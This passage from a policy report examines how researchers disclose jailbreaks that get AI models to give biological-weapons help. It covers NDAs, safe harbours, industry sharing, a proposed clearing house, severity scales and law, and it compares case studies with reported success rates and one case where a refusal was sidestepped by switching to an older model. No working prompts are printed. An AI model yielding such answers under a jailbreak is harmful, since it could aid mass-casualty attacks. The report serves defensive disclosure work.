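The developers have a good case for some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that if a participant posts a working prompt before the company fixes the flaw, anyone can use it. The company's biology questions also need protection, because leaking them could give attackers ideas and would spoil the test for later rounds. Even after the company fixes a jailbreak, variants may still work, or the jailbreak may work on another company's model. Anthropic justifies the NDA only as a way "to protect Program confidentiality", which doesn't explain why the programme has to be confidential.

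Companies that look for flaws may want secrecy, as may those that receive reports. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic works with other companies to find and fix software flaws. Techzine reports that these partners asked for confidentiality at the start because they feared becoming targets. Anthropic later let them share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including regulators and the press. Although the project concerns software flaws rather than jailbreaks, the change shows that a company can relax confidentiality when the reason for it weakens.

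Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 is much more open and also lets researchers report a jailbreak to other affected companies, but it doesn't pay them. That is odd, because Anthropic earlier argued, as cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid channel.

It is reasonable to treat biology differently, because publishing a correct answer about a weapon helps hardly anyone defend themselves. That is a reason to keep the answer secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say, once the company has fixed a universal jailbreak, that she found it in March and the fix took four months.

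Anthropic's other rules are harder to reconcile with permanent silence. In its policy for software flaws, the company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one. When Anthropic reports a flaw itself, its target is 30 or 45 days.

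Government advice also favours openness. In July 2026, cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published joint guidance on disclosure programmes, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that the agencies advise companies to avoid blanket restrictions such as NDAs and to state how long an embargo will last. The guidance is for software makers and online services, so a developer could reply that the agencies didn't have biological weapons in mind.

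A better NDA would treat the parts of record B-014 separately. It could cover the harmful questions and the 900-word answer permanently, and AP-07 until the researcher and developer agree that the fix works, or longer if the prompt still works on other models. The score, the date of the report and the time taken to repair Model A need protection only until the repair or a fixed deadline.

Secrecy can also make a finding look less serious. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a technique the full score for how easily an attacker could obtain it if the technique is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is a fair measure of the immediate danger, but if developers used the same rule for biology, a researcher who kept her promise of secrecy would lower her own finding's official severity. Publishing the score for each part of the scale would show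 that the rating was low partly because she had kept quiet.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the developer's usage rules, whatever the tester's motive. The developer can close her account, which may end the research. It might also sue her or accuse her of breaking hacking laws.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers voluntarily offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researcher followed established disclosure practices. The technical safe harbour would stop the developer from closing her account. She needs both, because a promise not to sue is little use if she loses access to the model.

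Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that power, so a researcher can't be sure she is protected until the company her findings embarrassed decides she acted in good faith.

In its software bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules, but it still reserves the "sole determination" of who has done so. The policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so the promise may not cover them. HackerOne, which runs the bounty, has a separate entry for an AI safe harbour, but Anthropic's was blank in that version of the policy. A blank entry gives testers nothing to rely on, though it isn't a refusal. The agencies behind the July 2026 guidance also recommend safe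 harbours, again for software makers and online services.

Copying the software rules wouldn't solve the problem, because some of them are a poor fit for jailbreaks. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and not to keep any data they collect. Someone who finds a way into a database can prove it with one harmless record. But to show that AP-07 is universal, the researcher had to get answers to dozens of harmful questions, and she needs to keep at least some of those answers as evidence. A safe harbour for jailbreaks would have to state how many questions she may ask and how she must store the answers.

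It would also bind only the company that offered it. To test AP-07 on three other developers' models, she would need permission from each developer. For now, researchers get the clearest permission by joining a bounty programme. Anthropic authorises participants in its programme to attack the model it gives them for that purpose, but only after they sign the NDA.

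## Who warns the other developers and governments?

Suppose AP-07 also works on two products from other companies, Model B and Model C. If the researcher tells only the developer of Model A, anyone who has the prompt can keep using it on the other two. Model A's developer has little commercial reason to warn its rivals. If the researcher reported through a bounty, her NDA may stop her from warning them herself, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the wording leaves this legally unclear. Before she signs, she should ask for written permission to tell other affected companies.

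Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher who notifies a dozen organisations herself could spend a day or more filling in forms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. One form has 7 fields and another has 53, and the systems classify harm in ways that don't match. Only three of the twelve allow anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic.

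### The developers' agreement

Some developers have promised to warn one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* outlines the agreement.

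The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons

AP-07 belongs to the first kind. Model A's ability to write the 900-word answer may belong to the third.

The companies may use what they learn for nine purposes, all concerned with safety or security. They may improve their safeguards, monitoring and threat detection, fix weaknesses in their own systems, and plan for incidents. They may also use it to test models, train them to close known safety gaps, do safety research and write internal policies. These limits should make companies more willing to share, since a rival isn't allowed to use a warning to build a more capable product. But the nine purposes don't include warning the public or a government,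 and the Forum says it is still exploring how to share with governments.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies and helped produce practical resources against misuse. The Forum gives no figures, and outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the companies shared, how many concerned biology, how quickly the warnings went out or which fixes followed. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't find out whether the other five heard about it.

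Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. That doesn't contradict the Forum, because a confidential channel leaves little evidence, but the public has only the Forum's word that sharing happens. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the channel. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of warnings sent and the usual time to a repair.

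The agreement also doesn't include SpaceXAI. Its Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, so a warning sent through the Forum could fail to reach the company that most needs it. The Forum plans to admit other leading developers.

### A neutral coordinator

CERT/CC can use a platform called VINCE to warn companies that have no agreement with one another. This matters for AI because someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other companies' products share it, according to Lauren McIlvenny in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. McIlvenny is a technical director at the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC.

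Her institute now has a team for AI flaws, which reviews these reports with CERT/CC. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies whose products use those developers' models. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public label for a software vulnerability.

Agreeing on a publication date is harder when several companies are involved. Suppose all three developers hear about AP-07 on the same day. Model A's developer blocks it after 14 days, Model B's developer blocks it after 40, and Model C's developer never replies. If the first company publishes the prompt as soon as its own model blocks it, people can use it against Model B for another 26 days. If everyone waits for Model C's developer, publication is delayed indefinitely.

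A coordinator could set a fixed disclosure deadline so that it doesn't have to wait for Model C's developer to reply. On that date, it should publish only a short notice like Project Zero's and keep AP-07 private for as long as the prompt still works on a capable model.

CVE numbers also don't suit hosted models very well. People who run an office program can look up whether their version has a flaw, but Longpre and colleagues point out that users of hosted software often can't see which version they have. Other people may also be unable to reproduce a flaw once the company has fixed it. A CVE number would still be useful to a hospital that has put its own filter around Model A, because the hospital would know to check that filter.

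### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearing house

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to let a person send one completed form to many organisations, including CERT/CC. They released a demonstration version on 1 July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step towards the clearing house they want, an independent body that would handle jailbreaks of any company's model.

| Function | Forum agreement | CERT/CC | FLARE-AI | Proposed clearing house |
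|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Member companies | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone who passes an identity check |
| Grading | Not described | Staff review | The reporter's own estimate | A common rubric, with outside specialists |
| Notification | Other members | Affected companies | Recipients the reporter chooses | All affected developers and relevant government bodies |
| Embargo | Not described | Usually 45 days | Records the reporter's plans | "Reasonable time", with no figure |
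| Public statistics | None so far | Notes on individual flaws | None | Frequency, severity and time to fix for each model |

Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI's form first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the relevant fields, up to 30, of which six are compulsory. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts on the design. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while developers wanted details such as the exact version of the model and whether the person had used a website or another company's product.

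At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach other organisations, a researcher has to download her report and send it herself, but she only has to write it once.

The clearing house would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak, but a coordinator doesn't need a name to receive one. An anonymous tip from a hobbyist may be as useful as a report from a university. The coordinator should, however, know who someone is before discussing an unfixed biological jailbreak with them.

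The clearing house would help most by grading severity. FLARE-AI has reporters estimate severity separately for individuals and for society, which suits biology because a jailbreak might do no harm to the person who typed it and great harm to others, but each estimate is still only the reporter's opinion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at many developers, finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. The clearing house would use one rubric for every company and bring in specialists to check the model's answers, making reports harder for developers to dismiss.

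Other developers also need to know how reliably a jailbreak works. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include statistics on how often a model gives the unwanted output. For record B-014, that figure would be 58 of 72 questions. The developer of Model B could then test AP-07 on its own biology questions and see whether Model B gives the unwanted output about as often.

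FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on what the report describes, and the reporter can change the selection. The researcher should check that list carefully, because it can include public incident databases as well as developers. Longpre and colleagues intend databases to receive only public information and developers to receive the full technical details. Even so, the researcher should leave AP-07 out of the form and out of any first message to a developer.

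FLARE-AI's form refuses reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to the proper authorities, because child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that people might attach illegal images as evidence. Some of the experts suggested a second, cleaned-up report that would identify the model without including the material. Longpre and colleagues describe special handling only for abuse material, but a fourth opening question could ask whether the report involves biological weapons. Anyone who answered "yes" would be told to leave out the prompt and the model's answer.

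The clearing house would notify developers and governments simultaneously, so the first company to hear of a jailbreak couldn't decide when officials find out. Once the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish with credit and pay her from a fund the developers supply. That funding could weaken the clearing house's independence, particularly if a company threatened to stop paying after a harsh grade.

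Its statistics would also need careful reading, because a company that attracts 200 testers will probably receive more jailbreak reports than one that attracts five, even if the first company's model is safer. Comparing how quickly companies fix jailbreaks is fairer, provided someone outside the company confirms that each fix works.

### A store of working jailbreaks

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about unfixed flaws creates a target for attackers. This is a serious objection in biology, because an attacker who broke into a clearing house might get working prompts for several companies' models, already sorted by severity. The attacker would then no longer need the skill or money to find one.

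FLARE-AI avoids keeping a central collection of reports. A reporter can generate and download a report without leaving a copy on the server, and doesn't have to send it to anyone. But every recipient of a report has a copy, and FLARE-AI delivers some reports by email. If a researcher sends AP-07 to eight organisations, someone could steal it from any of them.

The clearing house couldn't avoid storing data so easily, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training filters. But it could store much less than a full record. Once specialists have graded the 900-word answer, the clearing house can delete it and keep their verdict. It doesn't need the harmful questions either, since leading developers have their own. If AP-07 works only on hosted models, the clearing house could delete it once all those models have a confirmed fix, and keep a hash to settle later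 disputes. Prompts that work on open-weight models remain useful to attackers indefinitely, so the clearing house should pass those on to developers and delete them quickly.

Defenders of a clearing house can also point out that developers, bounty platforms and testing groups already hold collections of working jailbreaks, and that one well-guarded store might be safer than many ordinary inboxes. This is true only if those groups stop keeping their own copies, which the clearing house couldn't guarantee. The objection to a clearing house is therefore strong if it keeps a permanent archive of biological jailbreaks, but much weaker if it passes them on and deletes them.

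### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how serious a jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either one. The company couldn't immediately check its customers' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

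Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the officials' letter gave no specific details of their concern and that they had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a report that it believed was the reason for the directive. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

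Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new.

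But Anthropic was judging a criticism of its own product. It reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a public statement by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but this doesn't show how dangerous they thought the jailbreak had been.

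Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

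Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks. Anthropic's account doesn't include how Amazon's report reached the government, or whether Amazon used the Forum's channel first. The episode could make companies less willing to share, because one company's finding led to a rival's main product being unavailable for nearly three weeks. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties.

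### How severe is a jailbreak?

Anthropic responded by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding of no real concern, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score comes from adding four ratings. The last column below shows how each rating might apply to AP-07, although Anthropic designed the scale only for cyberattacks.

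| Rating | What raises it | AP-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that goes well beyond an attacker's existing tools | Depends on whether the 900-word answer is correct and hard to find elsewhere |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many different tasks | High: 58 of 72 questions |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill in using AI models | High for getting answers, but laboratory work remains |
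| Discoverability | A technique that is public or easy to find | Low while the researcher keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula has underestimated the danger, but they may not lower it. This rule makes it harder for a company to get an embarrassing score reduced, though the company can still dispute the four ratings.

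Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A model that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it, so the score falls to zero.

This works well for software, because the scanners that make a flaw easy to find also help people fix it. But a dangerous biological fact can become widely available before a treatment exists. Also, if Models A, B and C all give the same harmful answer when jailbroken, each developer could point to the other two and score its jailbreak at zero. A biological scale therefore needs a fixed comparison, such as an ordinary internet search, as in an uplift trial.

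The breadth rating would also need to change. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but in biology, one correct answer to the right question might matter more than 50 mediocre ones. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level when a particular output is severe enough. A biological scale should build severity into the score rather than leave it to reviewers' discretion.

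Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention BioTIER as one standard that developers could draw on for a biological rubric, but they don't explain how it would rate a jailbreak. BioDisclose grades answers by how detailed they are, from refusal to complete procedure. Those grades could contribute to a rating of capability gain, but a complete procedure copied from a textbook would get the top grade and add little to what an attacker could already find.

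### What governments receive

Governments learn about some jailbreaks by testing models themselves. Before Fable 5 came out, the US government, Britain's AISI, private groups and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Governments also hire testers such as FAR.AI, which tests released models for the European Union's AI Office.

After the suspension, Anthropic also promised to give selected US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It will notify officials when it or others identify significant jailbreaks, let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response, and send them its misuse reports before publication. These are voluntary commitments by one company, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks count as significant. An agreed severity scale would make it easier to check whether Anthropic keeps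 its promise to report significant jailbreaks.

Anthropic will also take part in a US government clearing house for software vulnerabilities, established by President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. It covers cybersecurity, so it isn't an obvious place to report a biological jailbreak. A researcher with no government contract can use FLARE-AI to prepare a report for a public agency, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty NDAs to include an exception that would let her send it.

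### What the law requires

No law in the European Union, California or New York clearly requires anyone to report a biological jailbreak that an outside researcher finds in a harmless test. The laws deal mainly with incidents, which Longpre and colleagues define as real-world events that have caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. They define a flaw as a weakness that might lead to an incident, so AP-07 is a flaw until somebody misuses it.

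The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 sets similar duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. A serious incident is one that has led to consequences such as death, serious damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but AP-07 would have to meet the definition, which centres on actual harm and on models that escape or deceive their developers. New York's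 RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

California's law also lets large developers redact the safety frameworks they must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

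Longpre and colleagues don't present FLARE-AI as a way to meet these legal duties, because it doesn't format reports for particular regulators. It could still help a researcher reach an organisation that knows where to forward her report.

The Forum sensibly wants legal definitions of an incident to stay narrow, because regulators who receive a report of every near miss may overlook the serious ones. It also argues that joining an information-sharing scheme shouldn't by itself create a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. This may be true, but the position suits the Forum's members, and it could allow six companies to know about a biological jailbreak for months before any government does.

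Lawmakers could require a developer to notify a government whenever it confirms a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, even if nobody has misused it. The notice would need only the model's name, the subject, the severity and the progress of the fix. Few reports would meet that threshold, so officials could read them all. A leaked notice would not contain a working prompt.

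## What did recent public reports of biological jailbreaks hold back?

Without such a law, people who get past a model's biological safeguards mostly decide for themselves whom to tell and what to publish. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of what they choose. The cases came from journalists, security companies, a Chinese laboratory and a developer.

### A prompt that still worked

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes how reporters used a single jailbreak prompt to get hundreds of answers about weapons from OpenAI's models. The prompt worked in 49% of tests on GPT-5 mini and 93% of tests on the older o4-mini. It also worked in 243 of 250 tests on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5, the flagship at the time, refused in all 20 of its tests.

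The reporters sent their findings to OpenAI, which had invited reports of flaws in August. They said they kept the prompt's wording secret because it still seemed to work on several of the models when they published. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that such requests break the company's rules, and that it constantly refines its models and holds contests to find weaknesses. NBC News gives no date for a fix.

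OpenAI can't repair downloaded copies of the two open-weight models, so if the reporters stick to their reason, they can never publish the prompt.

The reported failure rates combine several kinds of harmful questions, so they don't show how often the models failed on biology alone. The reporters also tried the prompt on Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, all of which refused to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. That is only weak evidence that these models were safer, because a prompt that works on one company's models may fail on another's, and someone looking for a weakness in Claude would have tried many prompts.

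### A pathogen and a company without names

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. It reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, in summer 2025 to test a chatbot before its release. He says the chatbot planned an attack in more detail than he had thought to ask for.

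Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considers them insufficient.

Leaving out the pathogen protects the public, but leaving out the company's name mainly protects the company. It may also keep attackers away from a product that is still vulnerable. Without the name, readers can't ask the company what it changed, and outside testers can't check whether the change worked. The unnamed company may be one of the three that the article criticises by name.

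Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as the chatbots he had used. The reporters gave the subject of several of his conversations in a phrase or two and quoted short fragments. He considered some other conversations too dangerous to share. Even disclosing a subject can create an idea hazard. Esvelt and other scientists told the newspaper they worried about giving attackers a road map, but they spoke anyway because they hoped public attention would push companies to make their products safer.

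Unlike Relman, another scientist named the product, Google's Deep Research, but withheld his own name because he feared professional reprisal. The tool had given him 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. He thought the instructions were partly wrong but still useful to someone with bad intentions. Google said that its newest models no longer answer that request.

The reporters also tested one fix. Esvelt had said that Anthropic changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the reporters asked about the threat, Claude refused but offered to continue the conversation with an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said the switch was intentional because older models are less likely to give harmful information. That may be true on average, but it wasn't true in this case. A researcher who confirms a fix should also test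 the older versions that customers can still use.

### Success rates from Cisco and Shanghai

The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation used tests by Cisco. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 88% and adds that biology experts judged some answers "dangerously accurate". The 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model it came from, how many attempts the testers made and what they counted as success. It is also unclear whether Cisco told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before the Journal published.

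In the same month, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The laboratory built a model that writes jailbreak prompts for biological questions and used it against 14 models, all of which the paper names. The attacks succeeded on 60% of questions with GPT-5.5 and 26% with Claude Opus 4.8. Three of the 14 models failed every time on a set of 100 specialised questions, and ten failed every time on a broader set of 200.

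These figures look far worse than FAR.AI's results for the best-defended models, but FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks. The Shanghai team counted a question as a success if automated checks found that any of a series of attempts on it had worked. The team had also trained its attack model on data from the collection that supplied the 100 specialised questions, which may have raised the score on that set.

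The paper outlines how the laboratory trained the attack model. Releasing that model would be much worse than releasing one attack prompt. Horvitz's team similarly considered the software that produced its protein designs more sensitive than the designs themselves. The laboratory reportedly followed coordinated disclosure, but it is not established which developers it told, when, or how they replied.

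### Mindgard's rules and Anthropic's own customers

On 29 September 2026 the BBC reported what Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had found in the Kimi models of the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard's published *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a developer that has to retrain its model to ask for more time, provided it protects users with filters or similar measures in the meantime. If a flaw poses a severe safety risk, Mindgard may notify people sooner or issue "limited defensive guidance" before day 30, while continuing to work with the developer.

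Limited guidance is a good format for disclosing a biological jailbreak, because a researcher can tell companies to add a filter without giving them the prompt. Mindgard's rule on retraining fits Kimi less well, because Moonshot has released Kimi models with open weights. It is unclear how Mindgard applied its rules to Moonshot.

Mindgard's record with other companies is mixed. Its *Disclosures* lists 156 flaws reported to 24 companies, which accepted 132 and had fixed 98, or about 63% of the total. The list includes ordinary software flaws, so the share of jailbreaks fixed could be quite different. Mindgard also adds the attack techniques it finds to its commercial product, so the tests it sells may use techniques the public never sees.

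Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 is a different kind of report because it concerns real users. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), it describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the activity. Users like these may not need a jailbreak if their questions look like normal science. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns that bad actors could "hide in plain sight" behind seemingly legitimate research.

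Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had promised to send selected US officials its misuse reports before publishing them. If it kept that promise, those officials saw the five cases before the public did, but whether it kept the promise is not established either.

### The cases compared

"Not established" in the table means that the accounts cited above don't settle the point. It doesn't mean that nobody took the step.

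| Case | Who tested | Whom they told first | What they printed | What they held back | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 2025 | Its reporters | OpenAI | Names of four weak models, failure rates, general subjects | The attack prompt and full answers | A general statement, with no date for a repair |
| The New York Times, April 2026 | Relman, Esvelt, an anonymous scientist and reporters | Relman told the company that hired him; the rest is not established | Three companies' names, subjects and fragments of conversations | Relman's pathogen and company; some of Esvelt's conversations; full answers | Three companies said the chats lacked enough detail to cause harm; Relman's company added safeguards |
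| Wall Street Journal and Cisco, July 2026 | Cisco's researchers | Not established | Three products, a top success rate of 88%, experts' verdict | Not established | Not established |
| *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, July 2026 | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Reportedly the developers; details not established | Names of 14 models, success rates, an outline of the attack model's training | Not established | Not established |
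| Mindgard and Moonshot, September 2026 | Mindgard | Not established | Findings on Kimi, through the BBC | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic's threat report, September 2026 | Nobody; Anthropic examined its users' activity | Not established | Five cases of suspected misuse | Not established | Anthropic blocked the activity |

The two fullest reports, from NBC News and The New York Times, withheld attack prompts and complete answers, showed some answers to outside scientists and published the developers' replies. Neither outlet said when it might release the withheld material, or how a sceptical researcher could apply to see it. A newspaper can't easily run a scheme like the one at IBBIS, but it could deposit its transcripts with an organisation that does.

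The cases differ more in how much they reveal about the models. The Shanghai laboratory printed rates for models from many companies, while the New York Times gave no rates. Mindgard has a written disclosure policy, and the broadcaster used a channel that OpenAI had opened. But *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found that 36% of 264 companies offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A reporter with a finding about a company without such a channel may have to start with its press office.

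### "Plausible-sounding text"

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI told the New York Times that the conversations didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. Google's spokesperson said the company's biologists had found the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations to be public and harmless. OpenAI's spokesperson said that one of the examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

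These replies rest on several claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would test it | Can a reader check it from the printed article? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong or incomplete | Specialists read the whole answer | No |
| The information is already public | Someone looks for it without the model | No, if the article leaves out the specifics |
| A person couldn't act on it | A trial with harmless tasks | Partly, from published trials |

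The trials give some support to what the developers say about novices. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the 153-person laboratory trial, makes almost the same point as Sanderford. He says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The same article contains evidence against her view. On the Virology Capabilities Test, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices with AI help scored 28%. The models therefore outperformed the experts, at least on a written test, but the novices lost much of that advantage.

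Two of the scientists in the New York Times article worry mainly about people with more training. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, compares a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and put back together, but he is concerned about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the conversations could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Anthropic's five cases in September also involved scientists. The developers' argument is a good one about beginners, but it does little to address the worry about people with more training.

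Even for beginners, the developers' own evidence is mixed. In spring 2025 Anthropic commissioned a study in which groups of eight to ten people without relevant experience had two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. NBC News reports that neither the group with Claude Opus 4 nor the group with only the internet produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, but the Claude group did better. The size of that advantage is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

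The claim that the information is already public has another weakness. In August 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor whom they accuse of preparing a poison attack. An investigator told the New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, according to public reports, he had asked for information that was already online. That may be true, but if the police are right, he still thought it was worth asking a chatbot.

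Readers who can't see an answer have to rely on the people who have, and some expert verdicts are much more useful than others. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers for the broadcaster. She found that individual steps often seemed correct but appeared to come from different sources and would probably not work together. The verdict in the Cisco case, "dangerously accurate", leaves out whether the steps would work together. An answer can be accurate at every step and still be useless as a plan, so Batalis and the Journal's experts could both be right.

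Ten answers is also a small sample, and NBC News doesn't explain how its reporters chose them. Even if they chose at random and a quarter of all the model's answers were complete and workable, there would be about a one in eighteen chance that none of the ten was. The conversations in the New York Times are instead likely to overrepresent alarming answers, because scientists presumably shared the ones that alarmed them most. They can show that a chatbot sometimes gives such answers, but not how often.

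The Shanghai paper does not make clear whether anyone physically made the models' designs. According to the abstract, laboratory checks showed that selected designs "can be physically realized". According to the introduction, the team did not carry out physical synthesis because of biosafety rules. Perhaps the two passages refer to different designs. This is the most important question in the dispute over whether the models produce only plausible text, and the laboratory could answer it in one sentence without publishing any biological details.

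A reader therefore can't tell from redacted material whether a particular answer was dangerous. But a newspaper could give readers much better grounds for trusting one side by taking 20 chatbot answers and 20 summaries that a biologist had compiled from ordinary searches, removing the labels, and asking several specialists to rate how useful each would be to an attacker. Similar ratings for the two sets would support Google's claim about public information, while much higher ratings for the chatbots' answers would weaken it. The newspaper could print all the ratings, including the disagreements, without printing the answers or summaries.

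While his contract lasts, Relman can't show the transcript to a sceptic unless the company agrees to release it, so even this method can't settle his case. The company doesn't have to defend itself because the public doesn't know which company it is.

### Whether to name a weak model

Naming a model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks warns the public but also helps attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum gives contradictory advice about doing so. Naming the model helps attackers less if they could have quickly found it themselves.

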